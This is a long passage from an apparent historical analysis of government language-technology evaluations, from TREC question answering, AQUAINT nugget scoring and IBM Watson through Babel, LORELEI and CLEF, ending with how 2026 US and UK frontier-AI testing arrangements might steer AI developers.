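Teams needed less of this machinery when they could return longer answers. The limit was either 250 bytes, about a paragraph, or 50 bytes, a few words. NIST's *Overview* of the 1999 track reports that the best systems found a correct response to more than two-thirds of the questions, and that fairly simple word matching was adequate at 250 bytes. A system could return the whole sentence about Aldrin and leave the reader to pick out the name. At 50 bytes, Voorhees and Tice (2000) found that explicit linguistic processing worked better than the methods used for document search. NIST later dropped the longer limit,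 and from 2002 it required exact answers. The stricter rules gave teams a reason to work on extracting names and dates, which was unnecessary when they could return paragraphs.

Research on question answering began before TREC. In the 1970s Wendy Lehnert built a system that sorted questions into 13 types, such as questions about causes or quantities. In 1993 Julian Kupiec of Xerox described MURAX, which answered Trivial Pursuit questions by searching an encyclopedia and picking out suitable phrases, much as the TREC systems later did. The TREC track gave many groups the same questions and a large collection of news to search. It also benefited from earlier campaigns. Burger and colleagues credit TIPSTER, the DARPA programme behind the first TREC, with much of the impetus for the parsers, named entity recognisers and extraction tools that older question answering systems had lacked.

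### AQUAINT and the harder questions

With AQUAINT, the agencies tried to move beyond such questions. NIST's *Question Answering Track*, a slide from TREC 2001, announces AQUAINT's launch alongside the new research plan. In describing the programme, ARDA contrasted isolated factual questions with the linked questions a skilled analyst asks while working on a larger problem. The journalist James Fallows, who attended an AQUAINT workshop in 2005, wrote that an ideal system could tell him how far California had risen or fallen among the states in school funding per pupil since the 1960s (quoted in Suber 2005).

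The programme was to last six years, in two-year phases. The National Business Center's *Acquaint Phase II* (2003), a call for proposals issued on ARDA's behalf, offered about $22 million for 15 to 20 projects. Funding was expected to be $200,000 to $300,000 a year for a study of one narrow problem by one or two researchers, and $600,000 to $900,000 a year for a more complete system. Teams in the first phase had worked on understanding questions, finding answers and presenting them. The second phase added work on cooperation between analyst and system, on varied sources and on judging how reliable an answer was. It also encouraged teams to combine statistical, linguistic and knowledge-based methods, because most systems had relied on only one.

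All the first-phase teams had to apply again, but TREC scores were not among the published selection criteria, which were scientific merit, usefulness to the intelligence community and cost. A bad TREC result might still have hurt a team's reputation with reviewers, but AQUAINT had nothing like GALE's yearly targets.

This left room for work that would not have directly raised a TREC score. One team held workshops in which professional analysts used its system on realistic problems, and the system asked them questions to clarify what they wanted to know. The TARSQI Project, at Brandeis, Georgetown and the Information Sciences Institute, developed programs to mark events and times in text so that users could sort information by date. It built on TimeML, a notation for events and times that came out of two earlier ARDA-funded workshops.

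The TREC track changed more slowly than the plan had envisaged.

| Round | Planned in the roadmap | Main content of the track |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Answers assembled from several documents; some questions with no answer | Short facts, some with no answer; small tests of lists and linked questions |
| 2002 | Follow-up questions within a topic | One exact answer to each factual question |
| 2003 | Answers that the system writes and justifies | Facts, lists and definitions |
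| 2004 | Summaries of one or more documents | Series of questions about one subject |
| 2005 | Expert questions, including predictions | Similar series, with a separate test on relationships |

Burger and colleagues had proposed that the fifth year include questions such as how likely the Federal Reserve was to raise interest rates at its next meeting. They called the schedule very ambitious and expected organisers might have to scale it back, so the delay does not mean the plan had no effect. Several of its ideas reached the track, but usually in a form that assessors could mark quickly. A list question, for example, requires information from several documents, but assessors can judge each item separately.

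Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes how this happened to individual questions. NIST's assessors chose subjects and wrote down what they wanted to know about them. Staff then edited the questions heavily and removed many of them, some because the documents had no answer and others because they asked for lists of things other than names. The subjects included Franz Kafka, the Khmer Rouge and Jar Jar Binks, and the Kafka series asked where and when he was born, what his ethnic background was and which books he wrote. The imagined questioner was an "average" reader of American newspapers, so the test largely no longer represented the sponsor's analysts.

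### Scoring a definition

AQUAINT affected the test most clearly through small trials of new kinds of question. NIST tried a scoring method on the programme's contractors and, if it worked, moved it to TREC, where anyone could enter. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a trial of questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" and "What is mold?" Six contractors submitted eight sets of answers to 25 of these questions. Dan Moldovan and BBN's Ralph Weischedel, who had both helped write the research plan, coordinated the trial.

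An assessor first read all the answers and listed the "nuggets", single facts that an answer either contains or does not. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good answer must include them. The others were acceptable but optional. Recall is easy to define:

R = vital nuggets found / vital nuggets on the list

Precision is harder, because assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in an answer. How many are there in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'"? NIST used length instead. Each nugget found, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision was 1 for an answer within its allowance, and otherwise

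P = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

which is simply the allowance divided by the length. NIST combined the two with the F-measure from MUC, but set β to 5, so that recall counted for much more than precision:

F = 26PR / (25P + R)

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" the assessor listed three vital nuggets: that he was an actor, his accident and his treatment. Three optional ones were his autobiography and his activism on spinal cord injury and on embryo research. One system returned five fragments, which covered his acting, his accident and his activism on spinal injury. It had found two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3. Its allowance was 300 characters and it had used only about 170, so its precision was 1:

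F = (26 × 1 × 0.667) / (25 × 1 + 0.667) = 0.68

Two of the five fragments, "the name attraction" and the one about *Rear Window*, matched no nugget, but they didn't lower the system's score because the response was still within the length allowance.

Padding generally lowered a score only a little. If the same system had added useless text until the answer reached 600 characters, its precision would have halved, but F would have fallen only to 0.66. If the extra text had happened to mention his treatment, F would have risen to 0.98. A developer who worked this out would return longer answers. In the trial, the two highest-scoring systems averaged 936 and 1,121 characters per answer. A terse system that averaged 165 came fourth by the main set of judgments, but first when recall had less weight. Voorhees called the value of 5 arbitrary, though she chose it to reflect assessors' greater concern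 with content. NIST lowered it to 3 for 2004, but recall still dominated the score.

### Disagreements between assessors

A second assessor independently judged every answer in the trial. All eight systems scored higher with the second assessor than with the first, and the best system's average rose from 0.69 to 0.76. But only two systems swapped places in the ranking, and their scores were almost equal. Voorhees reasonably concluded that the method could compare systems even though their scores depended on who judged the answers.

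The Reeve example shows why the scores move so much. If the assessor had considered his treatment optional, the same answer would have had perfect recall and an F of 1 instead of 0.68. One assessor's opinion about what belongs in a definition can therefore change a score more than a year of development work does.

Such effects partly cancel out over many questions, but TREC did not have many. With the 50 definition questions of 2003, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 before one could be 95% confident that the difference was real, and relatively few pairs of systems differed by that much. In 2004, 13 pairs of entries contained identical answers to the definition-like questions. Voorhees reports that assessors scored at least one question differently in nine of those pairs, and 12 of the 64 questions differently in one pair. That pair's average scores differed by only 0.012, so inconsistent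 marking was a smaller problem than the choice of questions and nuggets. Assessors also disagreed about short facts, as Voorhees and Tice had found in 1999, but a third person could settle whether those answers were right.

Nuggets also made it hard for teams to test themselves between rounds. Researchers could check a new system's factual answers against a list of acceptable strings from an earlier round, but a person had to read its definitions, because they might express a nugget in new words. In *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Lin and Demner-Fushman saw this as an obstacle to progress and proposed Pourpre, a program that estimates the score from the words an answer shares with each nugget. They took the idea from automatic scoring of translations and summaries, and like BLEU, Pourpre handles paraphrases poorly.

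### Facts against everything else

Twenty-eight groups entered in 2004. The most accurate system, from the Texas company Language Computer Corporation, answered 77% of the factual questions correctly and had an F-score of 62% on list questions. Two other groups got more than 60% of the factual questions right, but the fourth group got only 34%, and IBM and MIT got 31%. Scores dropped even more steeply on list questions, where the third-best group had an F-score of 26% and IBM had 20%. Accuracy and F-score are different measures, but a system that found one correct fact often could not find the rest.

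Systems also did worse on questions that depended on earlier ones. IBM's system got 44% of the opening factual questions right but only 27% of the later ones, such as "When was he born?" MIT's fell from 47% to 26%. There were only 62 opening questions, and the later ones may have been harder for other reasons, but the gap appeared for nine of the ten best groups. This was a poor sign for the sponsor, which wanted systems that could follow an analyst's line of thought.

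The final score gave half the weight to factual questions and a quarter each to list questions and to an open request for other interesting information about the subject. The same improvement therefore raised the overall score twice as much on factual questions as on the open request. Factual questions were also easier to practise on. Teams could still work on complex questions, but a team that mainly wanted a good TREC result had reason to start with factual ones.

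TREC later added harder tasks. In 2005 it adopted another AQUAINT trial, in which an analyst asked about relationships between people, organisations or events. One answer key's optional nuggets included the facts that the AUC, a Colombian paramilitary group, made money by taxing the drug trade and had links to government security forces. In 2006 and 2007, systems could question an assessor for a few minutes before giving their final answers. These tasks were closer to the original goal, but fewer groups took part in them than in the main task. When the track ended in 2007, researchers knew a good deal about finding facts and scoring definitions, but no system could do what the research plan had described for its fifth year.

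### From PIQUANT to Watson

IBM had taken part in the track from the start, and one of its researchers, John Prager, helped write the research plan. IBM's system, PIQUANT, received AQUAINT money. In 2003, Jennifer Chu-Carroll and colleagues at IBM reported that PIQUANT answered about 35% more questions correctly when it combined several methods and sources than when it used one. AQUAINT's second call for proposals, which came later, asked for such combinations, so on this point IBM may have influenced the sponsor as much as the sponsor influenced IBM.

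*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes IBM's attempt to use PIQUANT on *Jeopardy!*. A small group spent four weeks adapting the system and ran it on 500 old clues. It answered 13% correctly. On the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right 47% of the time. Winning contestants typically answered 40–50% of the clues in a game and got 85–95% of those right. Another TREC-style system, which Carnegie Mellon had worked on, answered 45% of the questions from TREC's 2002 round but fewer than 15% of the *Jeopardy!* clues.

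*Jeopardy!* clues are more convoluted than TREC questions, so some of this drop was inevitable. But the failures also correspond to things TREC had not required. Teams had a week to return their answers in 2004, while a *Jeopardy!* contestant has a few seconds. A wrong answer loses a contestant money, but in 2004 TREC scored it no worse than giving no answer. That year 22 of the 230 factual questions had no answer in the documents, and a system got credit for recognising this. IBM's best entry never reported that a question had no answer, while Language Computer's did so 14 times and was right 12 times. In 2002 TREC had scored systems' confidence by having them rank their answers from most to least certain, but it did not keep that measure.

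The usual first step, choosing the type of answer from a short list, also failed. IBM's researchers examined 20,000 clues and found about 2,500 different words for the type of answer required. The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. A program that could recognise people, places and dates would have been little help with a clue whose answer was a garment or a chess manoeuvre.

IBM therefore designed a new system, DeepQA. It proposes many candidate answers without first settling on an answer type, gathers evidence for each, and scores the evidence with more than a hundred different techniques. It learns from old clues how much weight to give each technique, then estimates the chance that an answer is right and uses that estimate to decide whether to press the buzzer. PIQUANT had already combined methods, but IBM had to do most of the work on confidence, breadth and speed after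 it stopped working on TREC's task.

AQUAINT made a real but limited contribution to Watson. It helped to pay for a team of about four people over several years, and IBM began the *Jeopardy!* project with researchers who already knew the subject and how a standard system worked. Without them, IBM might have started later or chosen a different challenge. But IBM supplied the much larger team and the computers, because it wanted a public contest like the chess match Deep Blue had won in 1997. Watson was also best at questions with one short, checkable answer. TREC had chosen such questions in 1999 because assessors could mark them, and AQUAINT had paid researchers to move beyond them.

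### The return of the nugget

In 2024 TREC started a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer using documents found by a search system. Participants submit a few paragraphs with references to their sources. These answers are close to what the agencies wanted in 2001, and the organisers again had to decide how to score answers that are not simply right or wrong.

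The organisers, who included Jimmy Lin, went back to nuggets. Lin had complained in 2006 about the labour of matching them by hand. The new version keeps the division into vital and optional facts, but a language model can now read the relevant documents, draft the list of nuggets, and decide whether each answer supports a nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is a form of recall over the vital nuggets. A limit on answer length replaces the old allowance of 100 characters per nugget, so a system cannot improve its score by writing indefinitely.

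Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) compared fully automatic scoring with a version in which NIST's assessors edited the nuggets and matched them to answers. On the first 21 topics, the two versions ranked 45 entries in a similar order. The same group later found weaker agreement on individual questions. This resembles the AQUAINT trial two decades earlier, in which two people gave the same answers different scores but ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Agreement on rankings is enough for comparing systems, but it doesn't tell an analyst whether a particular answer has left out something vital.

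Automatic matching lets a team score its own answers every hour, which removes the obstacle that made complex questions so slow to work on. But it also lets a team tune its system to the judge, with the same risk of circularity that search researchers have found in model-written relevance judgments. In 2025 the organisers moved to questions that describe a person's whole problem in several sentences, and also checked whether the cited documents supported the answers' claims. By then, language model developers had built systems that could attempt such questions, mostly for commercial reasons and without a TREC task to aim at.

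## Comparison cases: what grew without a campaign and what campaigns failed to produce

Companies built important language technology without government tests long before large language models. IBM developed statistical methods for speech and translation before DARPA tested either, and search companies developed some of their best ranking methods from data that no evaluation campaign supplied. Sponsors also set goals that researchers did not reach after years of testing, and later tried to get researchers to work on languages they had neglected. These cases are the closest available comparison group, although they differ in money, data and timing as well as in testing.

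### Statistical methods at IBM

Robert Mercer joined a new speech recognition group at IBM in 1972. When it announced a lifetime achievement award for Mercer, the ACL (2014) described the group as favouring probability and information theory over linguistic understanding. DARPA ran its first benchmark test 15 years after Mercer joined, so no campaign can have started this work.

Fred Jelinek's group scored its own systems, but no competitors took the same test, and few American laboratories followed its example. A colleague recalls in Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Fred Jelinek Dies at 77* that Jelinek's ideas at first drew "some hostile reviews" because of philosophical differences. Statistical methods became standard only after DARPA's tests began, which suggests that the tests helped to spread an approach Jelinek's group had developed. But computing also became much cheaper over the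 same period, and by 1987 many laboratories could run programs that few could have afforded in 1972. Either change could explain why other laboratories adopted statistical methods when they did.

Translation followed a similar course. Ney (2013) dates IBM's statistical translation system to 1988. The system learned from Canadian parliamentary debates, which exist in both English and French. DARPA's funding came later, probably in 1991 or 1992, since by 1992 the agency was assessing the translation systems it funded. In DARPA's 1994 evaluation, IBM's system did about as well as conventional systems such as Systran, though only from French into English. The team then left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies.

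The method stayed in use after their departure and had become standard by 2005, though the growing supply of translated text may have mattered more than the tests. IBM could also pay for years of unfashionable research out of its own profits. A university group with the same idea in 1972 would have needed a sponsor, and few American sponsors wanted to pay for speech recognition after John Pierce's attack on it.

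### Web search after TREC

Varian (2008), in *Why data matters*, describes the history of search as a series of advances that followed new data. Researchers digitised abstracts in the early 1960s and made rapid progress for two decades before slowing down. TREC's full-text documents and relevance judgments revived the field in 1992, but progress slowed again as each year's methods became harder to beat. The published scores for SMART and later systems are consistent with this pattern. Progress resumed when the web gave researchers links between documents.

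Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed PageRank as graduate students at Stanford, while working on a project funded by the National Science Foundation. PageRank ranks a page by how many other pages link to it and how good those pages are, so six links from major newspapers and the House of Representatives can count for more than 20 from friends' home pages. TREC's first collections, which included news articles and government notices, had no links between documents, so a team that worked only on TREC's ad hoc task would have had no reason to invent PageRank. Page and Brin offered the method to existing search companies, which turned it down, so they started their own company.

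The students had public money but no shared task or score to beat. Their case shows that a sponsor can choose test data that leaves out the information that turns out to matter most. It doesn't show that grants work better than campaigns, since most grants lead to nothing comparable.

TREC still contributed to early web search. Varian writes that researchers began with standard algorithms based on TREC, and the search engine Inktomi used a formula from a TREC paper. TREC's influence weakened as companies collected their own data. Google could see which results people clicked on, and by 2008 it had added more than 200 signals to its ranking. It built its spelling checker from records of searches instead of a dictionary. Varian told Rowe and colleagues that TREC's collections had not kept up.

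Varian was defending Google's practice of storing searches, so he had a motive to emphasise data. Commercial demand explains the later progress at least as well. Search companies were competing for a huge number of users and would have looked for better ways to rank results whatever NIST did.

### Why deeper understanding did not arrive

MUC-6 dropped two of its planned tests of deeper understanding, and AQUAINT ended without a system that could answer an analyst's questions in the way the research plan described. The metric, the difficulty of the problem and a loss of funding are all possible causes.

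Lost funding is the least convincing explanation. The government replaced MUC with ACE, and AQUAINT lasted at least as long as its sponsor had planned. But short deadlines had some of the same effect as a shortage of money because they made slow methods impractical, as New York University's team found at MUC-6.

The metrics did favour shallow methods, but they cannot be the whole cause. MUC scored filled-in forms and AQUAINT scored facts in free text, and neither produced a system that understood documents as its sponsor wanted. Research on meaning was already losing ground in the early 1980s, before the campaigns began. Laboratories that ignored the tests could pursue deeper methods, and they do not seem to have succeeded either.

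The best explanation for the slow progress on meaning is that the problem was hard. The MUC-6 volunteers could not agree on how to mark the structure of sentences, and organisers cannot score a task if people cannot agree on the right answer. The first systems that could attempt an analyst's questions used far more training text and computing power than anyone had in 1995. The campaigns may have delayed some useful work on meaning by drawing people away from it, but probably not by decades.

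GALE's failure to reach 95% translation accuracy is a different kind of miss, because the goal was clear. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that the error rate for unstructured Arabic audio fell from 35% to 10% by the end of the programme, a large improvement but still short of the goal. These figures may understate the progress, because Olive had put the *accuracy* of speech translation at 35% before GALE, which would make the initial error rate 65%. AFCEA's starting figure matches the error rate that DARPA allowed in the first year.

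### Hindi in 29 days

Sponsors had more success getting researchers to apply familiar methods to new languages. In 2002 DARPA was concentrating on English, Chinese and Arabic, and expected to adapt the technology cheaply to languages with few resources. The next year it tested that expectation by giving researchers a surprise language to work on.

Oard (2003) describes a ten-day rehearsal in March, in which eleven institutions collected material in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. According to a second paper by Oard (2003), a search system built during the rehearsal relied on a bilingual word list, rules for removing word endings and the Cebuano Bible. On the night of 1 June, DARPA's programme manager told the teams by e-mail that the real test language was Hindi.

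The USC Viterbi School of Engineering reported that within 29 days the teams had Hindi search, translation, name-finding and question answering, none of which they had in May. Much of the work was clerical, because almost every Hindi website used its own character encoding and the teams had to convert them all before a program could learn from the text.

Hindi turned out to be a poor test of translation with scarce data. *Experiments with a Hindi-to-English Transfer-based MT System* (Lavie, Vogel and colleagues, 2003) reports that the teams found more than 1.5 million words of Hindi text with English translations. Lavie's group at Carnegie Mellon had designed a system for languages with very little data, which learns grammatical rules from a few thousand sentences translated by bilingual people. It scored 5.47 on NIST's automatic measure, while the best statistical system scored 7.61. When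 the group then compared its own systems using only about 50,000 words of training text, the rule-learning system beat the statistical one.

DARPA had therefore chosen a language on which the method researchers already favoured would do best. To encourage methods for scarce data, a sponsor would have had to limit the data, as Lavie's group did. The group was already working on languages with little data before the exercise, with money from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, so the exercise did not start that research.

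Eduard Hovy, who led one of the main teams, said at the time that the exercise showed how researchers could combine what they already knew, and that it "doesn't really represent new research challenges for us". EIZIE's *Call it Mission*, a reprint of a Wired article, quotes him and adds that nobody planned to keep funding the Hindi systems. But researchers in Hyderabad cleaned up the Hindi data, and Bojar (2010) was still using it seven years after the exercise. The speed of the exercise probably owed more to the general-purpose statistical methods the teams brought with them than to anything they invented that June.

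### Babel and the value of withholding things

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US Director of National Intelligence, made scarce training data part of the test. From 2012 to 2016, its Babel programme paid teams to build keyword search for telephone conversations in some 25 languages, including Zulu, Igbo, Guarani and Dholuo. An analyst would type a word, and the system would find where someone had said it.

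Few researchers had chosen to do such work, even when an evaluation offered it. In *Babel*, the programme's opening briefing, Harper (2011) notes that few had entered the non-English parts of an earlier NIST evaluation of spoken keyword search.

Babel's score for each keyword is

TWV = 1 − (P_miss + 999.9 × P_FA)

P_miss is the share of a word's occurrences that the system missed. P_FA is the number of false alarms divided by roughly the number of seconds of speech in which the word did not occur. The organisers averaged the result over all the keywords. Suppose a word occurs 10 times in 10 hours of speech, and a system finds 6 and raises 3 false alarms. P_miss is 0.4 and P_FA is 3/35,990, which becomes 0.083 after weighting, so the score is 1 − (0.4 + 0.083) = 0.52. Each false alarm lowers the score by about 0.03 and each miss lowers it by 0.1. If the word occurs only once, missing it lowers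 the score by a full point, as much as 36 false alarms would, so teams had a strong reason to work on rare words.

Harper kept Babel's minimum average score at 0.3 for all four years, whereas GALE had raised its required score each year. Harper instead cut the time to build a system for a surprise language from four weeks to three, two and finally one. The plan also reduced the share of training speech that came with a transcript from all of it to at most half.

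This changed what at least one team built. *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting* (Gales, Knill and Ragni, 2017) explains that IARPA supplied no pronunciation dictionaries in the program's last two years, so their group at Cambridge derived a word's sounds from its spelling. Earlier researchers had mostly tried this with the Latin alphabet. The new systems were about as accurate as those with dictionaries. They got 52.7% of words wrong in Kazakh, compared with 53.5% with a dictionary, and 69.5% in Telugu, compared with 69.1%.

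The choice of metric mattered too. The Cambridge group had about half a million words of Pashto transcripts and collected another 105 million words from the web. Adding the web text reduced the recogniser's word error rate only slightly, from 44.1% to 43.8%, but it raised the search score for keywords missing from the transcripts from 0.24 to 0.41. A team working only on word error rate might have decided that the web text was not worth collecting.

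Rubino concludes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that the teams proved they could build effective keyword search in one week. The minimum target was a score of 0.3, which a system with no false alarms could reach while missing 70% of an average keyword's occurrences, so "effective" is a generous word for it. The better systems exceeded that target. Scores for one standard Cambridge design ranged from about 0.3 for Igbo to 0.6 for Georgian, the last surprise language. But the final year's evaluation concentrated on packs with 40 to 80 hours of transcribed speech, whereas an earlier year had used only three hours, so the teams had not shown that they could work with the least time and the least data at once.

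Rubino writes that scores helped determine each team's status. Only two of the four original teams, those led by BBN and IBM, reached the final evaluation, so IARPA seems to have been more willing than DARPA to drop a contractor.

Deep learning is the main rival explanation for Babel's results. It was transforming speech recognition in the same years, and Gales and colleagues say that work on low-resource languages followed the general direction of the field. Deep learning explains the better accuracy more easily than it explains the choice of languages. Companies had little commercial reason to search telephone calls in Dholuo, and the sponsor's rules directly explain the work on spelling.

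### MATERIAL and LORELEI

IARPA's next programme, MATERIAL, began in 2017 and combined several technologies in one test. A user typed an English query, and the system had to find relevant speech or text in a language such as Somali and then summarise it in English. Paid online workers read only the summaries and decided whether each document was relevant. The system's score could rise if a summary helped them reject an irrelevant document, or fall if it led them to reject a relevant one.

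IARPA barred teams from buying outside language expertise because it wanted methods that would transfer to any language. But languages still needed different treatment. Reducing words to their stems helped with Swahili and Somali but not Tagalog. Rubino, writing midway through the programme, reports more about such findings than about how well the systems worked. Teams probably would not have built these combined systems for Somali without IARPA's funding, but cheaper machine translation might soon have led someone to build similar ones.

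DARPA had a more urgent use in mind for LORELEI, which NIST evaluated from 2016 to 2019. DARPA's *Situational Awareness for HADR* (2014) promised systems that could help relief workers within 24 hours of a disaster in a region whose language had little technology. Teams found out which language they would be tested on only when the test began. They submitted results after a day and after a week, and in the earlier rounds also after a month. Their systems translated text, found names, and filled in "situation frames", which recorded who needed rescue, food or medicine, and where.

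Tzoukermann, Christianson and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in Low-Resource and Endangered Languages*, say that the last task "was designed to steer researchers" towards systems for relief workers. Some of them worked on the programme for DARPA, so they are well placed to describe its purpose but less independent in judging its success.

In the final laboratory test, the systems found names in Odia and Ilocano almost as well as in English, and did 85% as well on situation frames. Both results are relative to English, so a system that did badly in English could match them by doing only slightly worse in Odia. People also often disagreed about the correct situation frames, the same problem the MUC-6 volunteers had in 1994.

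In a 2019 disaster exercise in Montenegro, participants posted 811 simulated messages, of which 332 described a need. The system's recall was 72% and its precision 60%, and it named the right type of need in 70.5% of the cases it detected correctly. Multiplying recall by 70.5% gives about 51%, so roughly half of the needs reached the organisers with the right label. Tzoukermann and colleagues nevertheless report that the organisers could identify every disaster, which is possible if several people posted about each one.

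LORELEI's organisers also wanted researchers they did not pay to work on the same problems, so they opened the evaluation to everyone, according to *Overview of the DARPA LORELEI Program*. *Overview of the NIST 2016 LoReHLT evaluation* reports that 21 teams registered for the first open round, on Uyghur, but only 8 took part. Better general methods for transferring what a system learns from one language to another could account for much of LORELEI's accuracy, but not for the situation frames, which DARPA invented.

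### What lasted after the money ended

Researchers were still using Babel's recordings eight years after IARPA stopped funding the program. *BUT Opensat 2019 Speech Recognition System (2020)* describes how Brno University of Technology, which had worked in BBN's team, continued to extend its multilingual training methods for a NIST test on Babel's Pashto data. *The Faetar Benchmark (2024)* says that benchmarks for low-resource speech began with Babel, and that NIST reused the data for open competitions in 2020 and 2021. *Written Term Detection Improves Spoken Term Detection (2024)* tested keyword search on five of Babel's languages.

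*Basic Language Resources for 31 Languages (Plus English)* (Tracey and Strassel, 2020) describes the data that LORELEI left for 31 languages besides English. Public release could be slow. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *LORELEI Uyghur Incident Language Pack* (2024) appeared in a public catalogue eight years after the test it was collected for.

This is good evidence that the data continued to make some research easier, but weaker evidence that the sponsors changed the field's priorities, because interest in these languages was growing for other reasons. Peterson (2022) attributes that growth partly to the technology's general maturity and its spread to more of the world's speakers. Some languages also remained neglected. *Babel (2025)*, a paper about an unrelated language model with the same name, found that Hindi, Swahili, Tamil and Standard Arabic were underexplored in earlier multilingual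 models, even though DARPA had spent many years on Arabic. The paper defines scarcity by a language's share of public web text, which a few contracts cannot change much.

### CLEF and NTCIR

Campaigns outside the United States offer another comparison, although they partly descend from TREC. The Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF) began as a TREC track in 1997 and became a separate European campaign in 2000. It tested searches across languages, such as finding French documents with a German query, and later added images and question answering.

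*The Scholarly Impact of CLEF (2000–2009)* (Tsikrika, Larsen and colleagues, 2013) counted 873 papers in CLEF's first ten years of proceedings. Google Scholar listed 9,137 citations to them, an average of about 10 each. Scopus, a more selective database, listed 905, about a tenth as many. The most-cited quarter of the papers received 72% of the citations.

Organisers' overviews made up 11% of the papers but drew 30% of the citations, while participants' papers made up 86% and drew 64%. Other researchers apparently valued the tasks and data more than most of the competing systems. Citations to a task often peaked in its second or third year and then fell. Citations to a speech search task recovered when its organisers replaced news broadcasts with conversations, so organisers may need to keep changing a task to hold researchers' attention.

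Citations show that researchers used CLEF's work, but not what they would have done without it. Europe had many languages and plenty of demand for tools that worked across them, so Spanish and German universities had reason enough to study the subject anyway. Spain produced more of the papers than any other country.

NTCIR, a similar series in Japan, is harder to judge, partly because it had no comparable assessment when Tsikrika and colleagues made their count. The only other campaign that had one was TRECVid, TREC's offshoot for video. Japanese laboratories also had their own reasons to work on searching Japanese text, so NTCIR's existence alone is little evidence that it steered research.

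### The cases side by side

| Case | Means of influence | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech recognition | In-house tests; DARPA's tests came later | Method began 15 years before DARPA's tests and spread after them | High that no campaign started it; moderate that tests spread it |
| IBM translation | In-house research; DARPA money and tests came later | Matched conventional systems by 1994; later became standard | High that no campaign started it; moderate that tests spread it |
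| Web search | TREC's data and methods at first; then links and search logs | Largest advances came from data outside TREC | High that TREC's influence declined |
| Deeper understanding | Task definitions and grants | Sponsors' aims not reached | Moderate that difficulty was the main cause |
| Surprise-language exercise | Deadline and pooled data | Working Hindi tools in 29 days | Low that it changed later research |
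| Babel | Contracts tied to scores, limited resources, shared data | Keyword search in a week; data still in use in 2024 | High for funded teams; moderate for other researchers |
| MATERIAL | Contracts and a combined task | Search and summaries across languages | Moderate for funded teams; low for other researchers |
| LORELEI | Contracts, a new task, shared data | About half of needs correctly labelled in a field exercise | High that it set the funded teams' task; low for other researchers |
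| CLEF | Shared tasks, data and meetings | 873 papers and about 9,100 citations in ten years | High that researchers used it; low that it redirected them |
| NTCIR | Shared tasks, data and meetings | No comparable citation study by 2013 | Low |

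## Programme records and developers' decisions: can safety evaluations steer AI companies today

Babel and LORELEI changed what their contractors built partly because the contractors needed the sponsor's money. The companies that build the most capable AI models fund their research with sales and investment, so a government that wants to influence them has to give them another reason to care about its tests.

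IARPA and DARPA still use the old arrangement. Since 2020, each has run a programme on AI and security in which teams competed on withheld material, and both programmes clearly influenced what the teams built. But the teams came from universities, research contractors and security companies, while frontier developers mainly supplied models for others to use.

### The government's testers

A small unit of the US Commerce Department tests frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the centre to test their models before and after release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations,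 some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers learn little about whether a model could help with an attack if it refuses to.

The centre depends on the companies' cooperation and has little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lasted a few days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own organisation, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics fear officials could now mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president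 could bring the centre more influence and money.

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order directing several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer can also decline, since the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

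Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It funds outside research too, and in 2025 it and several partners launched a fund of about £15 million for work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The European Union relies more on law. Its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that do not comply, but the developers run most of the tests themselves.

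NIST also has newer evaluations that look more like its old ones. In ARIA, which it launched in 2024, evaluators check how an AI application responds to set prompts, try to make it fail, and watch people use it for ordinary tasks. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A good score could matter to a developer whose customers ask for one.

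### Who holds the four means of influence

DARPA's contractors helped decide what the first speech tests contained, but in 2026 the public argument was about the government's access to models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that a draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed version allows 30. Developers still write most of the tests they run on their own models, so they define most of the tasks. The NSA and its partner agencies define the tasks for cyber capabilities, the only area the order covers.

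The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News later found that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Secrecy has an advantage, because developers cannot tune a model to a test they have never seen. But unless the agencies share detailed results, which the order permits "as appropriate", a classified test gives a company's engineers no metric like BLEU to work with between rounds.

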